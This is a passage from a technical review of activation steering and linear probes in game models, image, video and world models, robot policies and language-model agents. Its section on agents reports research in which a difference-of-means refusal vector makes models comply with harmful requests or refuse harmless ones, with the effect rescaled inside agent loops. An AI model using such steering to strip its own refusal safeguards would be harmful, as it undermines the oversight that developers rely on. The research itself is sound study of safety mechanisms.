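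Human games, unlike random ones, also involve players of different strengths, as measured by Elo rating. A model that can infer a player's strength from earlier moves will predict later ones better. Karvonen's skill vector is a difference of means between 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players. He applied it at every character in 5,000 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at its weakest setting (about 1300 Elo). The table gives the share of points won, with draws counting as half.

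| Model and starting position | Unedited | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The large gains came after random openings, probably because the random moves lowered the model's estimate of the players' skill, so it predicted more weak moves. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Adding the vector counteracts that estimate and restores ability the model already has, which would explain why it helps so little from the standard position. The 2.7-point gain there may also be partly due to selection, since Karvonen reports the best result from several layers and strengths.

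The improvements are better evidence than the declines. Any sufficiently harmful edit could make a model lose games, and Karvonen reports no random-vector control, although more than 98% of the steered models' moves were still legal. A random vector would seldom more than double a win rate. The skill vector was tested in complete games, where each move changed the model's next input, so it meets the strictest standard for transfer.

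### Skill as an input

Later chess models take the player's rating as an input. One of them is Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at a given rating and is a transformer with a convolutional front end. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones.

Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating, so the model still encoded this information when it blundered. Jiao and colleagues strengthened the sparse autoencoder features most associated with each concept, choosing the strengths on separate training positions. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. Retraining only the output layer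 raised it to 82.8%, so strengthening the features achieved less than half of that improvement. Jiao and colleagues tested single moves, whereas Karvonen tested whole games.

The best layer for such edits may vary with skill. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each attention head in the newer Maia-3 at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most were deeper in the network, especially for tactics such as knight forks.

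### What sparse autoencoders find in game models

Board games are a useful test of sparse autoencoders because researchers know exactly what is on the board. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on a chess transformer and more than 500 on Othello-GPT. For each property of the board, they found the feature that predicted it best and took its F1 score. The average of these scores measures how much of the board the autoencoder covers, and it equals 1 only if every property has a perfectly matching feature. Some features corresponded to recognisable concepts, including a knight on f3 and a rook that threatens a queen anywhere on the board. The researchers tested how well features detected board properties but didn't use them to steer the models.

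Sparse autoencoders can miss information that a probe finds easily. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which they found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT. In Cao and colleagues' own experiments, though, autoencoders helped to detect illegal moves. A score based on how far the activations jump from one move to the next ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, and about 75% when computed from the features of their best autoencoder. They also trained probes to distinguish different kinds of rule violation, but left for future work whether pushing activations in the probes' directions makes the model break the rules.

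### Routes and logged behaviour

Predicting a route is closer to an agent's task than listing legal moves, because the route has a destination. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) tests a transformer that predicts a taxi's moves through a street network. After the taxi reaches intersection X, the edit replaces its position with another intersection, T:

h ← h + αu_T − βu_X

Here u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections, computed either as a difference of means or with a probe. Both intersections are one move from the destination, but they require different moves. A single edit at layer 11 produced the move that is correct from T in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with 8.0% for the directions of random intersections and none without an edit. The method worked in more than half of the tests for 94.0% of 4,202 intersections. As with the cheese vector, the edit changes a location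 that the network represents, in this case the taxi's, while the destination stays the same. The test stops after one move, so it doesn't show whether the taxi would reach a more distant destination.

A decision transformer is trained on an agent's logs to predict each action from the earlier observations and actions and the total reward still to come. The user can then set the reward input high or low, so changing it is a natural baseline for any steering vector meant to change how well the agent performs.

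Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a six-layer transformer first to imitate the logged behaviour of a scripted program and then with reinforcement learning. The agent sorts shapes into buckets under one of two hidden rules and learns from each rejection which rule applies. One autoencoder feature was active when the agent opened an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, a guess that succeeds about half the time. Tan and colleagues did not edit the features. They had also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's actions, so it isn't surprising that some features matched those actions.

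### From AlphaZero's activations to grandmasters

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, uses a convolutional network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that probes can predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although it never saw a human game. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) found concepts in a version trained on Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, and tested whether the program used them to win. The program's moves improved on these tests about halfway through training, and moves chosen with search improved earlier than moves chosen by the network alone. Both studies read activations and observed play.

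Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that humans don't yet have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into a preferred and a rejected line, the concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. The inequality needs a margin, because v = 0 satisfies it as written. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

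Most of these vectors were not useful. The researchers used each one to pick positions that illustrate its concept, trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on them, and tested it on new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they were too easy to express in terms of human games. Four leading grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying positions for the remaining concepts.

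Schut and colleagues used concept vectors to select positions for people and other networks to learn from. The lessons show that those positions have something learnable in common, but they don't test whether the vectors can steer play. The researchers also amplified the vectors inside AlphaZero and report that its moves became more consistent with the concepts. This is evidence that steering affects the choice of move, but not that it affects the course of a game.

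### Looking ahead in Leela

Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can edit one square at a time. Much of this work uses a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, described in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). The network outputs a probability for every legal move without search.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested the network on puzzles whose best line is at least three moves long. They took the activations for one square from a slightly altered position and inserted them while the network processed the original. This strongly affected the chosen move only for certain squares. They concluded that the network represents later moves in the best line and uses them to choose the current one. Their method edits activations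 by inserting those from another position, rather than by adding a vector for a concept. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that learned priors can override this look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) steered a newer Leela network with features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. In their main example, White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%. When they removed a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6%. Taking the actual pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. When they instead copied to h7 a feature for the squares Black's rook defends, as if the rook protected the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

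The close match between removing the feature and removing the pawn suggests that the feature is labeled accurately. The evidence is otherwise thin. Most of it comes from this one position, where Lin and colleagues made no comparison with random features and had selected features for their influence on the candidate moves. They also didn't play out any games.

### Comparing the two kinds of training

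| Network | Training | Activations | Largest effect tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Predicting random games | Edited | Next move |
| Karvonen's chess models | Predicting human games | Edited | Whole games |
| Maia-2 | Predicting human games | Edited | Next move |
| Taxi model | Predicting routes | Edited | Next move |
| Shape-sorting agent | Imitation, then reward | Only read | None |
| AlphaZero in Hex | Self-play | Only read | None |
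| AlphaZero in chess | Self-play | Mostly read, with one set of edits | Choice of move |
| Leela | Self-play | Edited | Next move |

Probes can decode concepts from both kinds of network, but their scores aren't directly comparable. Othello-GPT and Karvonen's models have to compute the board from a list of moves. AlphaZero and Leela receive the board as input, so a probe could detect a knight on f3 from the raw input alone. A fair comparison would use concepts that neither kind of network receives directly, such as threats.

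Edits also change moves in both kinds of network, but the evidence is much stronger for transformers trained on game records. Nanda and colleagues and Karvonen each tested a standard edit on thousands of cases, or close to it, while the most detailed results for Leela come from a single position. Only Karvonen's skill vector has been shown to have an effect over whole games. This may partly reflect which experiments researchers have chosen to run, since they could also play thousands of games with a steered Leela.

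Training a transformer by prediction is neither sufficient nor necessary for steering to work well. The championship version of Othello-GPT was trained this way, and it was hard to steer. The Sokoban agents were neither transformers nor trained on records, but edits to their box plans often worked.

Training can affect how easily a network is steered even when the architecture stays the same. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compares transformers that solve Rubik's cubes. Editing a model's internal representation of the cube's state redirected its next move more often if the model had been explicitly trained on that state. This suggests that what a network has to predict affects how much its behaviour depends on a representation that can be edited.

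Karvonen's models were trained to predict the moves of both strong and weak players, so they learned several ways to play and a way to choose between them. The skill vector shifts that choice. Leela's policy learns only from a search for winning moves, so subtracting a similar vector from its activations might damage its play without making it resemble a weaker player.

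## Do vision models and world models respond to linear directions?

Researchers edited images with linear directions several years before they steered language models. Image classifiers, image generators, and some video generators and robot policies respond to such directions. There is much less evidence for the world models that reinforcement learning agents use to predict the results of their actions. Probes can decode a good deal from these models, but researchers have rarely edited a world model's internal state and tracked the effects.

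### Concept activation vectors in image classifiers

In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors to test whether an image classifier uses a concept that people can name, such as stripes. The researcher runs photographs of striped things and random photographs through the classifier, then trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the probe's direction, pointing towards the striped set.

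The test measures how the score for a class would change if the activations moved slightly along v. If hₖ computes the score for class k, such as "zebra", from the activations f(x), the sensitivity for image x is

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ gives the change in the score per unit change in each activation. The result is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many sets of random photographs and accepted a concept only if this share consistently differed from one half.

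The test goes beyond decoding because the sensitivity depends on how the later layers use the direction. If they ignore it, the sensitivity would be zero even if a probe could read the direction. However, the test records only the sign of the effect of a vanishingly small edit. Steering uses large edits, which can have different effects.

### Age, pose and other directions in image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. In 2015, eight years before the cheese vector, Radford and colleagues averaged the codes of a few generated faces of each kind and found that "smiling woman" minus "neutral woman" plus "neutral man" gave a smiling man. They also subtracted the average code of faces looking one way from that of faces looking the other way, and used the difference to rotate new faces. Both experiments used difference-of-means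 vectors.

InterFaceGAN, a method from 2020, finds directions for age, pose, smiling and glasses with linear classifiers. It changes a face by moving its code z along the direction n for an attribute:

z′ = z + αn

Making a face older often also added glasses, presumably because older people wear them more often in the training photographs. To separate the two, the method subtracts from the age direction n₁ the part that points along the glasses direction n₂, which leaves n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂ when both directions have length 1.

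GANs are an easy case for steering because the edit applies to the network's random input, called a code. A code of 512 standard normal numbers has a length of about 22.6. Moving it 3 units at right angles to itself increases the length only to 22.8, so the edited code still resembles those used in training. Adding a vector to the middle of a policy network may produce activations unlike any from training. The generator also runs only once, so the edit can't affect its later inputs, as it can in a policy network.

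Newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps. Researchers have edited these models' activations with contrasting prompts to erase concepts or change style. *SHIFT* (2026) keeps a separate edit for each token of the text prompt instead of one averaged direction.

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using a language model trained to describe the final image from the activations. Under the tightest of three limits on how much the image could change, this method succeeded 40.6% of the time, averaged over eight attributes, compared with 16.8% for Concept Sliders, which makes small learned changes to the weights. Under the loosest limit, the rates were 81.2% and 75.8%, so much of the method's advantage comes from changing the rest of the image less when it changes an attribute.

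### Steering CLIP with sparse-autoencoder features

CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It can classify a photo without further training by comparing the photo's vector with the vectors of texts such as "a photo of a tractor" and choosing the closest. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) steered the image vector at the last layer of CLIP's image encoder.

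They trained a sparse autoencoder on unlabelled images. For each new image, they multiplied the strengths of all its active features by the same factor γ, decoded the result, and subtracted the ordinary reconstruction. They added this difference to the image vector x at a strength λ and rescaled the sum to the original length. Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant b, the vector before rescaling is

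x + α(x − b) + αε, with α = λ(γ − 1)

Here b is close to the average image vector and ε is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The edit therefore moves each image's vector away from the average and exaggerates the image's distinctive features. For example, accuracy on tractors rose from 55% to 80%, mostly because CLIP no longer misclassified them as lawn mowers.

The table gives accuracy on nine datasets for the smaller of the two CLIP versions tested. The shared autoencoder was trained on the first three datasets combined.

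| Dataset | Unsteered | Autoencoder for this dataset | Shared autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 58.1% | 59.7% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 27.7% | 18.6% |
| Food101 | 80.7% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Flower102 | 63.7% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Caltech101 | 78.5% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% |
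| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

Steering helped on every dataset when the autoencoder came from similar images, though usually by less than 4 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, several methods that adapt the text prompt did better, reaching about 62% to 63% accuracy. The shared autoencoder made aircraft, scenes and birds harder to recognise, and it reconstructed the bird images worse than guessing the average would have. Chatzoudis and colleagues used the reconstruction error to decide when to skip steering. This prevented most of the damage, but mainly by turning steering off. At one threshold, it steered only 0.09% of aircraft images and 7% of scenes.

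The formula also makes it unclear how much the features contribute. If the autoencoder is perfect, ε is zero and the edit is just α(x − b), which can be computed from the average image without an autoencoder. A fair control would amplify x − b directly.

Choosing which features to amplify had a much larger effect. Chatzoudis and colleagues found similar training images for each photograph, grouped them by their true labels, and amplified the features that distinguished the largest group from the rest. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 82.0%. A difference of means between the same groups, without the autoencoder, reached 81.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet it reached 80.4%, compared with 73.3% for the sparse features. Much of the gain in these results comes from the true labels, which a deployed classifier wouldn't have.

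Directions also affect what vision-language models write about images. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds or subtracts the weights of probes for visual concepts and gives examples in which the scene description changes accordingly but otherwise stays accurate.

Other features can hide a direction for position. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (Wang and Gao, 2026), shuffling the colours of objects changed a vision-language model's answers about which objects were closer in 41.0% of cases, almost as often as scrambling their positions (48.6%). Wang and Gao averaged each object's activations over many random layouts, so position cancelled out and only features such as colour and shape remained. Removing those features left a subspace that closely matched the objects' real layout. They report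 that this subspace controls the model's spatial answers.

### Changing motion in generated videos

Steering a video model could change how things move as well as how they look. Some studies use encoders, which turn video into activations but don't generate video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) probes two encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, for physical quantities, and *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) edits a VideoMAE encoder. An encoder produces neither frames nor actions, so it has no behaviour to change. Researchers have to measure an edit's effect with another probe or a separate output network, which can confirm only that the edit moved the representation.

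Video generators allow a stronger test. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three that learned to remove noise from videos. They simulated 200 videos each of rolling balls, collisions and projectiles. They added noise to the videos, recorded the models' activations, and trained linear probes to predict physical quantities from those activations. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

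At the highest noise level, probes on the models' input predicted nothing, while probes on the activations could still decode the speed and direction of a rolling ball. For gravity and launch angle, probes on the activations scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher in R² than probes on the input, even when the input was nearly clean. The information was concentrated around the moving object. Averaging over the 1% to 2% of tokens near it gave better predictions than averaging over the whole video.

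Kneifl and colleagues then used probe directions as steering vectors and reversed the direction a ball rolled in a generated video. The probes had separate weights for different positions in the video, so the vectors were tied to places in the image, much like the cheese vector. They demonstrated steering only for rolling direction, although they could decode many more quantities. Generating a video also involves no agent, so there is no closed loop.

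### Where a world model keeps the current situation

Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents, learns to predict the consequences of its actions and then practises on its own predictions. Its latent state is the vector, or set of vectors, that stands for the current situation. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe two parts: a recurrent memory hₜ and a random part zₜ. Leaving out the memory for simplicity, the model updates the state in two ways:

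with an observation: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

without one: zₜ ~ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

While the agent acts, it uses the first rule, which takes in the latest image oₜ. It imagines the future by applying the second rule repeatedly, with no images to correct its predictions. In *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced Dreamer, the policy chooses actions from the latent state and learns to maximise the rewards predicted in these imagined rollouts. Editing the latent state could therefore change both the agent's next action and the future it imagines.

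In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each image into a latent state z, and a predictor estimates the next state from recent states and actions. Training minimises the squared distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² between the predicted state and the one the encoder computes from the next image, so the model never has to reconstruct the image itself. An extra penalty stops the encoder from giving every image the same vector, which would make prediction trivial.

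Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LiND-JEPA*, explain how such a model can control a robot without a policy network. It learns from recorded trajectories without rewards. A planner then tries many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one that minimises

‖ẑₜ₊ₕ − z_g‖²

where H is the number of steps and z_g is the latent state of an image of the goal. This makes it easier to separate beliefs from goals than it was in the maze. Adding a vector to zₜ changes where the planner starts from, while adding one to z_g changes what it tries to reach. If a direction for the position of a block worked reliably, moving z_g along it should make the robot put the block somewhere else.

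### What linear probes recover

In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) compared four models on six simulated robot tasks. They added moving distractors that had no effect on the task, such as two wobbling grey boxes. They trained linear probes for the distractors' positions and for the task state, which included the positions of the robot and the object it had to move. The "diffusion steering" in the title means planning with the random noise from which a policy generates actions, not editing activations.

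All four models learned from about 200 human demonstrations per task. This version of Dreamer learned to imitate actions rather than maximize reward. The table gives average R² over the six tasks.

| Model | How the representation is learned | Task state | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Rebuilding images | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| LeWM, a JEPA | Predicting latent states | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| RecWAM | Rebuilding images | 0.78 | 0.73 |
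| LeWAM, a JEPA that also predicts actions | Predicting latent states and actions | 0.80 | 0.00 |

A model that has to reconstruct the whole image needs to represent the grey boxes, while a JEPA can leave out what it can't predict or doesn't need. Dreamer's average R² for the distractors combines 0.81 on a cube-lifting task with at most 0.23 on each of the other five tasks. The two JEPA models offer no linear direction for steering the distractors, but there is probably no reason to steer them.

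A model can represent the right quantities without representing them linearly. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that one kind of JEPA linearly recovers the independent variables behind its images if and only if those variables have Gaussian distributions. The position of a ball bouncing between two walls, for example, is not Gaussian. The theorem concerns exact recovery, so a linear probe may still work approximately for such variables.

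High probe scores are also weak evidence that a model is useful for control. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares versions of LeWM on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block. The original version solved the task 49.3% of the time and the best version solved it 92.7% of the time, although probes for the task state had the same R² of 0.90 on both.

Part of the reason is that a probe on the current state can't detect mistakes in the model's predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated pole on a cart. They gave a planner the exact state and added noise only to the predicted transitions. The probes' R² stayed at 1 while the reward fell.

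Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also found the opposite mismatch in trained agents. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which both learn from reward, could earn high rewards even though their latent predictions became inaccurate after a few steps. When the researchers removed TD-MPC2's policy, value and reward networks and planned with its latent predictions alone, the image-based versions did much worse on two of the three tasks, because the policy had been making up for the bad predictions. An edit might therefore change such an agent's actions as intended but affect its predictions of the future quite differently, so researchers need to measure both.

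### Edits inside learned game simulators

The closest experiment to steering an agent's world model is in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), which uses two learned simulators of Atari games: IRIS, a transformer that predicts tokens representing parts of the screen, and DIAMOND, a diffusion model. Other researchers built both so that agents could learn from reward inside the simulation, but the simulators themselves learned by predicting the game.

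In Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, compared with −1.31 for a probe on the raw pixels. Probes for the paddle's position scored above 0.999 in both models, but a probe on the pixels scored 0.9989, so this result gives little evidence that the models learned anything about the paddle. In IRIS, a probe on the part that turns the screen into tokens already reached an R² of 0.83 for the ball, and the transformer added only 0.02.

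Zhang then added probe directions to IRIS's activations at a range of strengths α and measured the change in its next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which captures how much the probabilities changed but not which tokens became more likely. The divergence rose steadily with the size of α, with correlations of 0.96 or more. Zhang interprets this as evidence that the model uses these representations.

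The correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. For small edits along almost any direction w, including a random one, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½α² wᵀFw

where F describes how sensitive the probabilities are to each activation. It must therefore grow as α does. Over evenly spaced strengths starting from zero, α and α² have a correlation of about 0.96 or 0.97, which is what Zhang observed. The divergences were also small, at 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle at α = 40. A random-vector control would help, but a more direct test would decode the predicted frames and check whether the ball had moved left when the edit pointed left.

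There seems to be no published test on Dreamer-style agents that edits the latent state along a probe direction and measures both the imagined rollout and the resulting action. The closest work is *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), which gives a Dreamer model an extra input describing the version of the environment it is in. Switching this input after the model has observed part of an episode makes it imagine how the episode would continue in a different version. However, the model learned to use this input during training, whereas steering would have to find a direction that nobody built in.

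### What repeated prediction does to an edit

An edit to an image classifier passes through the remaining layers once. In a world model, the edited state goes through the same learned dynamics at every imagined step. If δ is a small edit and Jᵢ is the matrix that describes how the model's prediction at step i responds to small changes in its state, the edit after k steps is approximately

δₖ = Jₖ₋₁ … J₁J₀δ

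An edit that shrinks by a fifth at each step is down to 11% of its original size after ten steps, while one that grows by a fifth reaches 6.2 times its original size. The matrices can also rotate the edit. If they rotate it by 30° per step, it is at right angles to the direction the researcher chose after three steps, and a probe for the original concept no longer detects it.

Some of these changes are correct. If an edit makes a ball faster, the ball should be in a different place a moment later, and friction should slow it down. To tell correct changes from errors, researchers could set a real simulator to the state the edit is supposed to represent, take the same actions, and compare the results.

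*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for changes to actions instead of latent states. Vakalis applied alternative actions to a simulated running cheetah, both in the simulator and in three LeWM models, then used a linear probe to read the cheetah's speed five steps later. The probe predicted the current speed reasonably well, with an R² of about 0.6. But the models' predictions of how the actions would change the speed had an R² between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than predicting no effect.

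The models did respond to the actions, and the overall change they predicted in latent state had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 with the real one. But along the directions the probe used for speed, the predicted change was nearly unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Five models of a different design shrank the effect towards zero instead. On a second task, only one of three LeWM models showed the severe distortion. A latent edit goes through the same dynamics as the effect of an action, so it could be distorted in the same way, but Vakalis did not test this directly.

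Learned dynamics can also undo an edit. Berger and colleagues found that imagined rollouts of Dreamer's latent model from unfamiliar states tended to drift back to regions well covered in training, even when the real environment would have gone elsewhere. They call this a qualitative observation because it rests partly on two-dimensional plots. A strong steering vector can easily produce an unfamiliar state, so the rollout might return to familiar regions and lose the effect of the edit. The model may also overestimate the reward, because the familiar regions often come from successful behaviour. A high imagined reward would then be poor evidence that the edit had worked.

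When the agent acts in the real environment, each new image also updates its latent state, which should weaken any edit that contradicts the image. The same edit might therefore last longer in imagined rollouts than in the real environment. Researchers would also have to choose which part of the state to edit. In DreamerV3, the random part consists of choices among discrete options. Vakalis could reliably decode the task variable only from the scores that determine the probabilities of those options, not from the sampled options or the recurrent memory.

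One possible remedy is to build a model in which the fate of an edit is easier to predict. Shen and colleagues split the latent state into two parts and made one of them follow a linear rule:

ẑₜ₊₁ = K(aₜ)zₜ

Here K(aₜ) is a matrix that depends only on the action. For a fixed sequence of actions, multiplying these matrices gives the exact effect of an edit on that part of the state at every later step, whatever the edit's size. The model solved 91.8% of planning tasks with nearby goals and 69.5% with distant ones, so the restriction doesn't prevent good planning. Shen and colleagues designed the model to improve prediction, and no one has yet tried to steer it.

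### Steering world action models

World action models, which predict future video and a robot's actions together, have produced the clearest steering results of the models in this section that control something. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* tests three of them. All three are based on video generators and learned robot control from recorded behaviour, not from reward. Steering was meant to help them complete simulated household tasks despite a tilted camera, an unusual gripper starting position, or image noise.

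The researchers ran each model on normal and disturbed inputs and took the difference between the mean activations. They then either added this vector at a constant strength or used a feedback method, which measures how far the activation is from a target along the steering direction and calculates a small correction at each layer. The feedback loop runs through the layers of the network, not through the robot's surroundings. The table gives average success rates, with standard errors of roughly 4 to 5 points.

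| Model | Disturbance | Unsteered | Constant vector | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
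| LingBot-VA | Gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The constant vector helped a lot against noise in two models but made little clear difference to the other disturbances. Noise affects every frame in much the same way, so one fixed correction can suit the whole episode. A vector computed on one task also worked on others, in one case raising success from 10% to 80%. But no single direction worked for all tasks, so the researchers chose tasks for which Cosmos-Policy represents the disturbance similarly.

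These tests measure results over whole episodes, so they meet the strictest standard for transfer. They don't compare the success rates with those from a random vector, but as with Karvonen's skill vector, the largest gains are probably too big for a random vector to produce. The edits change how the model processes a disturbed image while the task stays the same, so they are closer to correcting a belief than to giving the robot a new goal.

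LingBot-VA did not benefit from steering, and the researchers had predicted this from its activations. They reduced the activations to three dimensions and measured how well a flat boundary could separate normal from disturbed inputs. Separation was good in the other two models and poor in LingBot-VA. Across tasks and models, better separation went with larger gains from steering. Braun and colleagues found a similar predictor in language models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LingBot-VA, because the researchers reused the task groups they had found for Cosmos-Policy. Without steering, LingBot-VA also handled noisy images much better than the other models did. If noise barely changes its activations, there may be little for a steering vector to correct.

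## Do agents built on language models inherit their steerability?

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as a database search, and adds the results to its prompt. The weights stay the same, so researchers can test the same steering vector in a chat and in an agent. Robot policies built on vision-language models differ more from chatbots because they have had additional training, mostly on recorded robot movements, and output motor commands instead of text.

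### The same vector in a chat and in an agent

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, compared chats with agents using open models of up to 9 billion parameters. The main steering vector was a difference of means between 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. Pushing activations one way along it makes a model comply with harmful requests, and pushing them the other way makes it refuse harmless ones. Each test request appeared once as an ordinary chat message and once, word for word, in an agent loop. The agent used ReAct, a format in which the model writes down a thought, calls a tool and reads the result before it answers. The ratio

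T = Δ_agent / Δ_chat

compares how much steering changes the refusal rate in the two settings. If steering lowers the rate by 20 points in chat and by 30 points in the agent, T is 1.5.

"Present" in the title means that the added direction still reaches the late layers. In the three models where Pinto measured this, its strength in those layers was 83% to 116% of its strength in chat. "Rescaled" means that the same direction has a different effect on behaviour. The table gives T for vectors that reduce refusal, estimated from about 200 requests per model.

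| Model | T | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.00 | 1.68 to 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.41 | 1.14 to 1.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.26 | 0.96 to 1.66 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.24 | 0.99 to 1.55 |
| Starling-7B | 1.14 | 0.92 to 1.43 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.60 |

The vectors clearly had more effect in the agent for two models and clearly less for one. For each model, a result counted only if the learned vector outperformed all five random control vectors of equal length.

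The range of usable strengths also varies across models. A strength is useful for this comparison only if it clearly shifts refusals in chat without removing nearly all of them in the agent. In Qwen2-7B, only one strength met both conditions, because the next two left the agent refusing almost nothing. Both strengths tested in Qwen2.5-3B had that effect, so T is undefined for that model. The usable range in Yi-1.5-9B was so narrow that a first search in coarser steps missed it. A developer who copies a strength from chat could therefore steer one model's agent too strongly and another's too weakly.

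T also depends on the behaviour. Steering Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmless requests worked at least 3.68 times as well in the agent as in chat. A vector for flattery had a T of 0.78, with an interval that includes 1. Under the account by Bigelow and colleagues described in the first section, context changes only the starting probability of a behaviour, and steering contributes the same amount in every context. When Pinto fitted that account to Qwen2.5-7B, its prediction for refusing harmless requests was off by 67 percentage points.

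To find the cause, Pinto added the agent's components to the chat one at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ReAct format alone accounted for the whole increase, and the tool's results added nothing. Steering only before the first tool result reproduced 88% of the full gain, while steering only after it reproduced none. The format also caused the change in Gemma-2-9B, where steering became stronger, and in Yi-1.5-9B, where it became weaker.

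So the rescaling comes from how the prompt is written and has little to do with a closed loop. The experiment could hardly have detected a loop effect, because the tool was a lookup that returned the same value whatever the steered model did. The score also depended on whether the model refused or complied in its text, not on whether the agent carried out a harmful task.

The steering vector must be applied continuously for its effect to last. Pinto copied the model's complete internal state from a steered first turn into an unsteered run. This changed refusals by 2.5 points, which is within chance variation, compared with 50 points under continuous steering. Most edits to the Sokoban agent's memory similarly wore off.

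### Choosing and calling tools

Steering can also change which tool an agent uses. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a difference-of-means method that needs only two or three example requests per tool. To switch from tool a to tool b, the researchers subtracted a's average activation from b's and added the result once, at the last token of the prompt. At the last layer, this edit directly affects only the next token, which begins the tool's name, so it can't switch between two tools whose names both start with "get_". In a set with four such tools, it could make at most 165 of the 210 possible switches.

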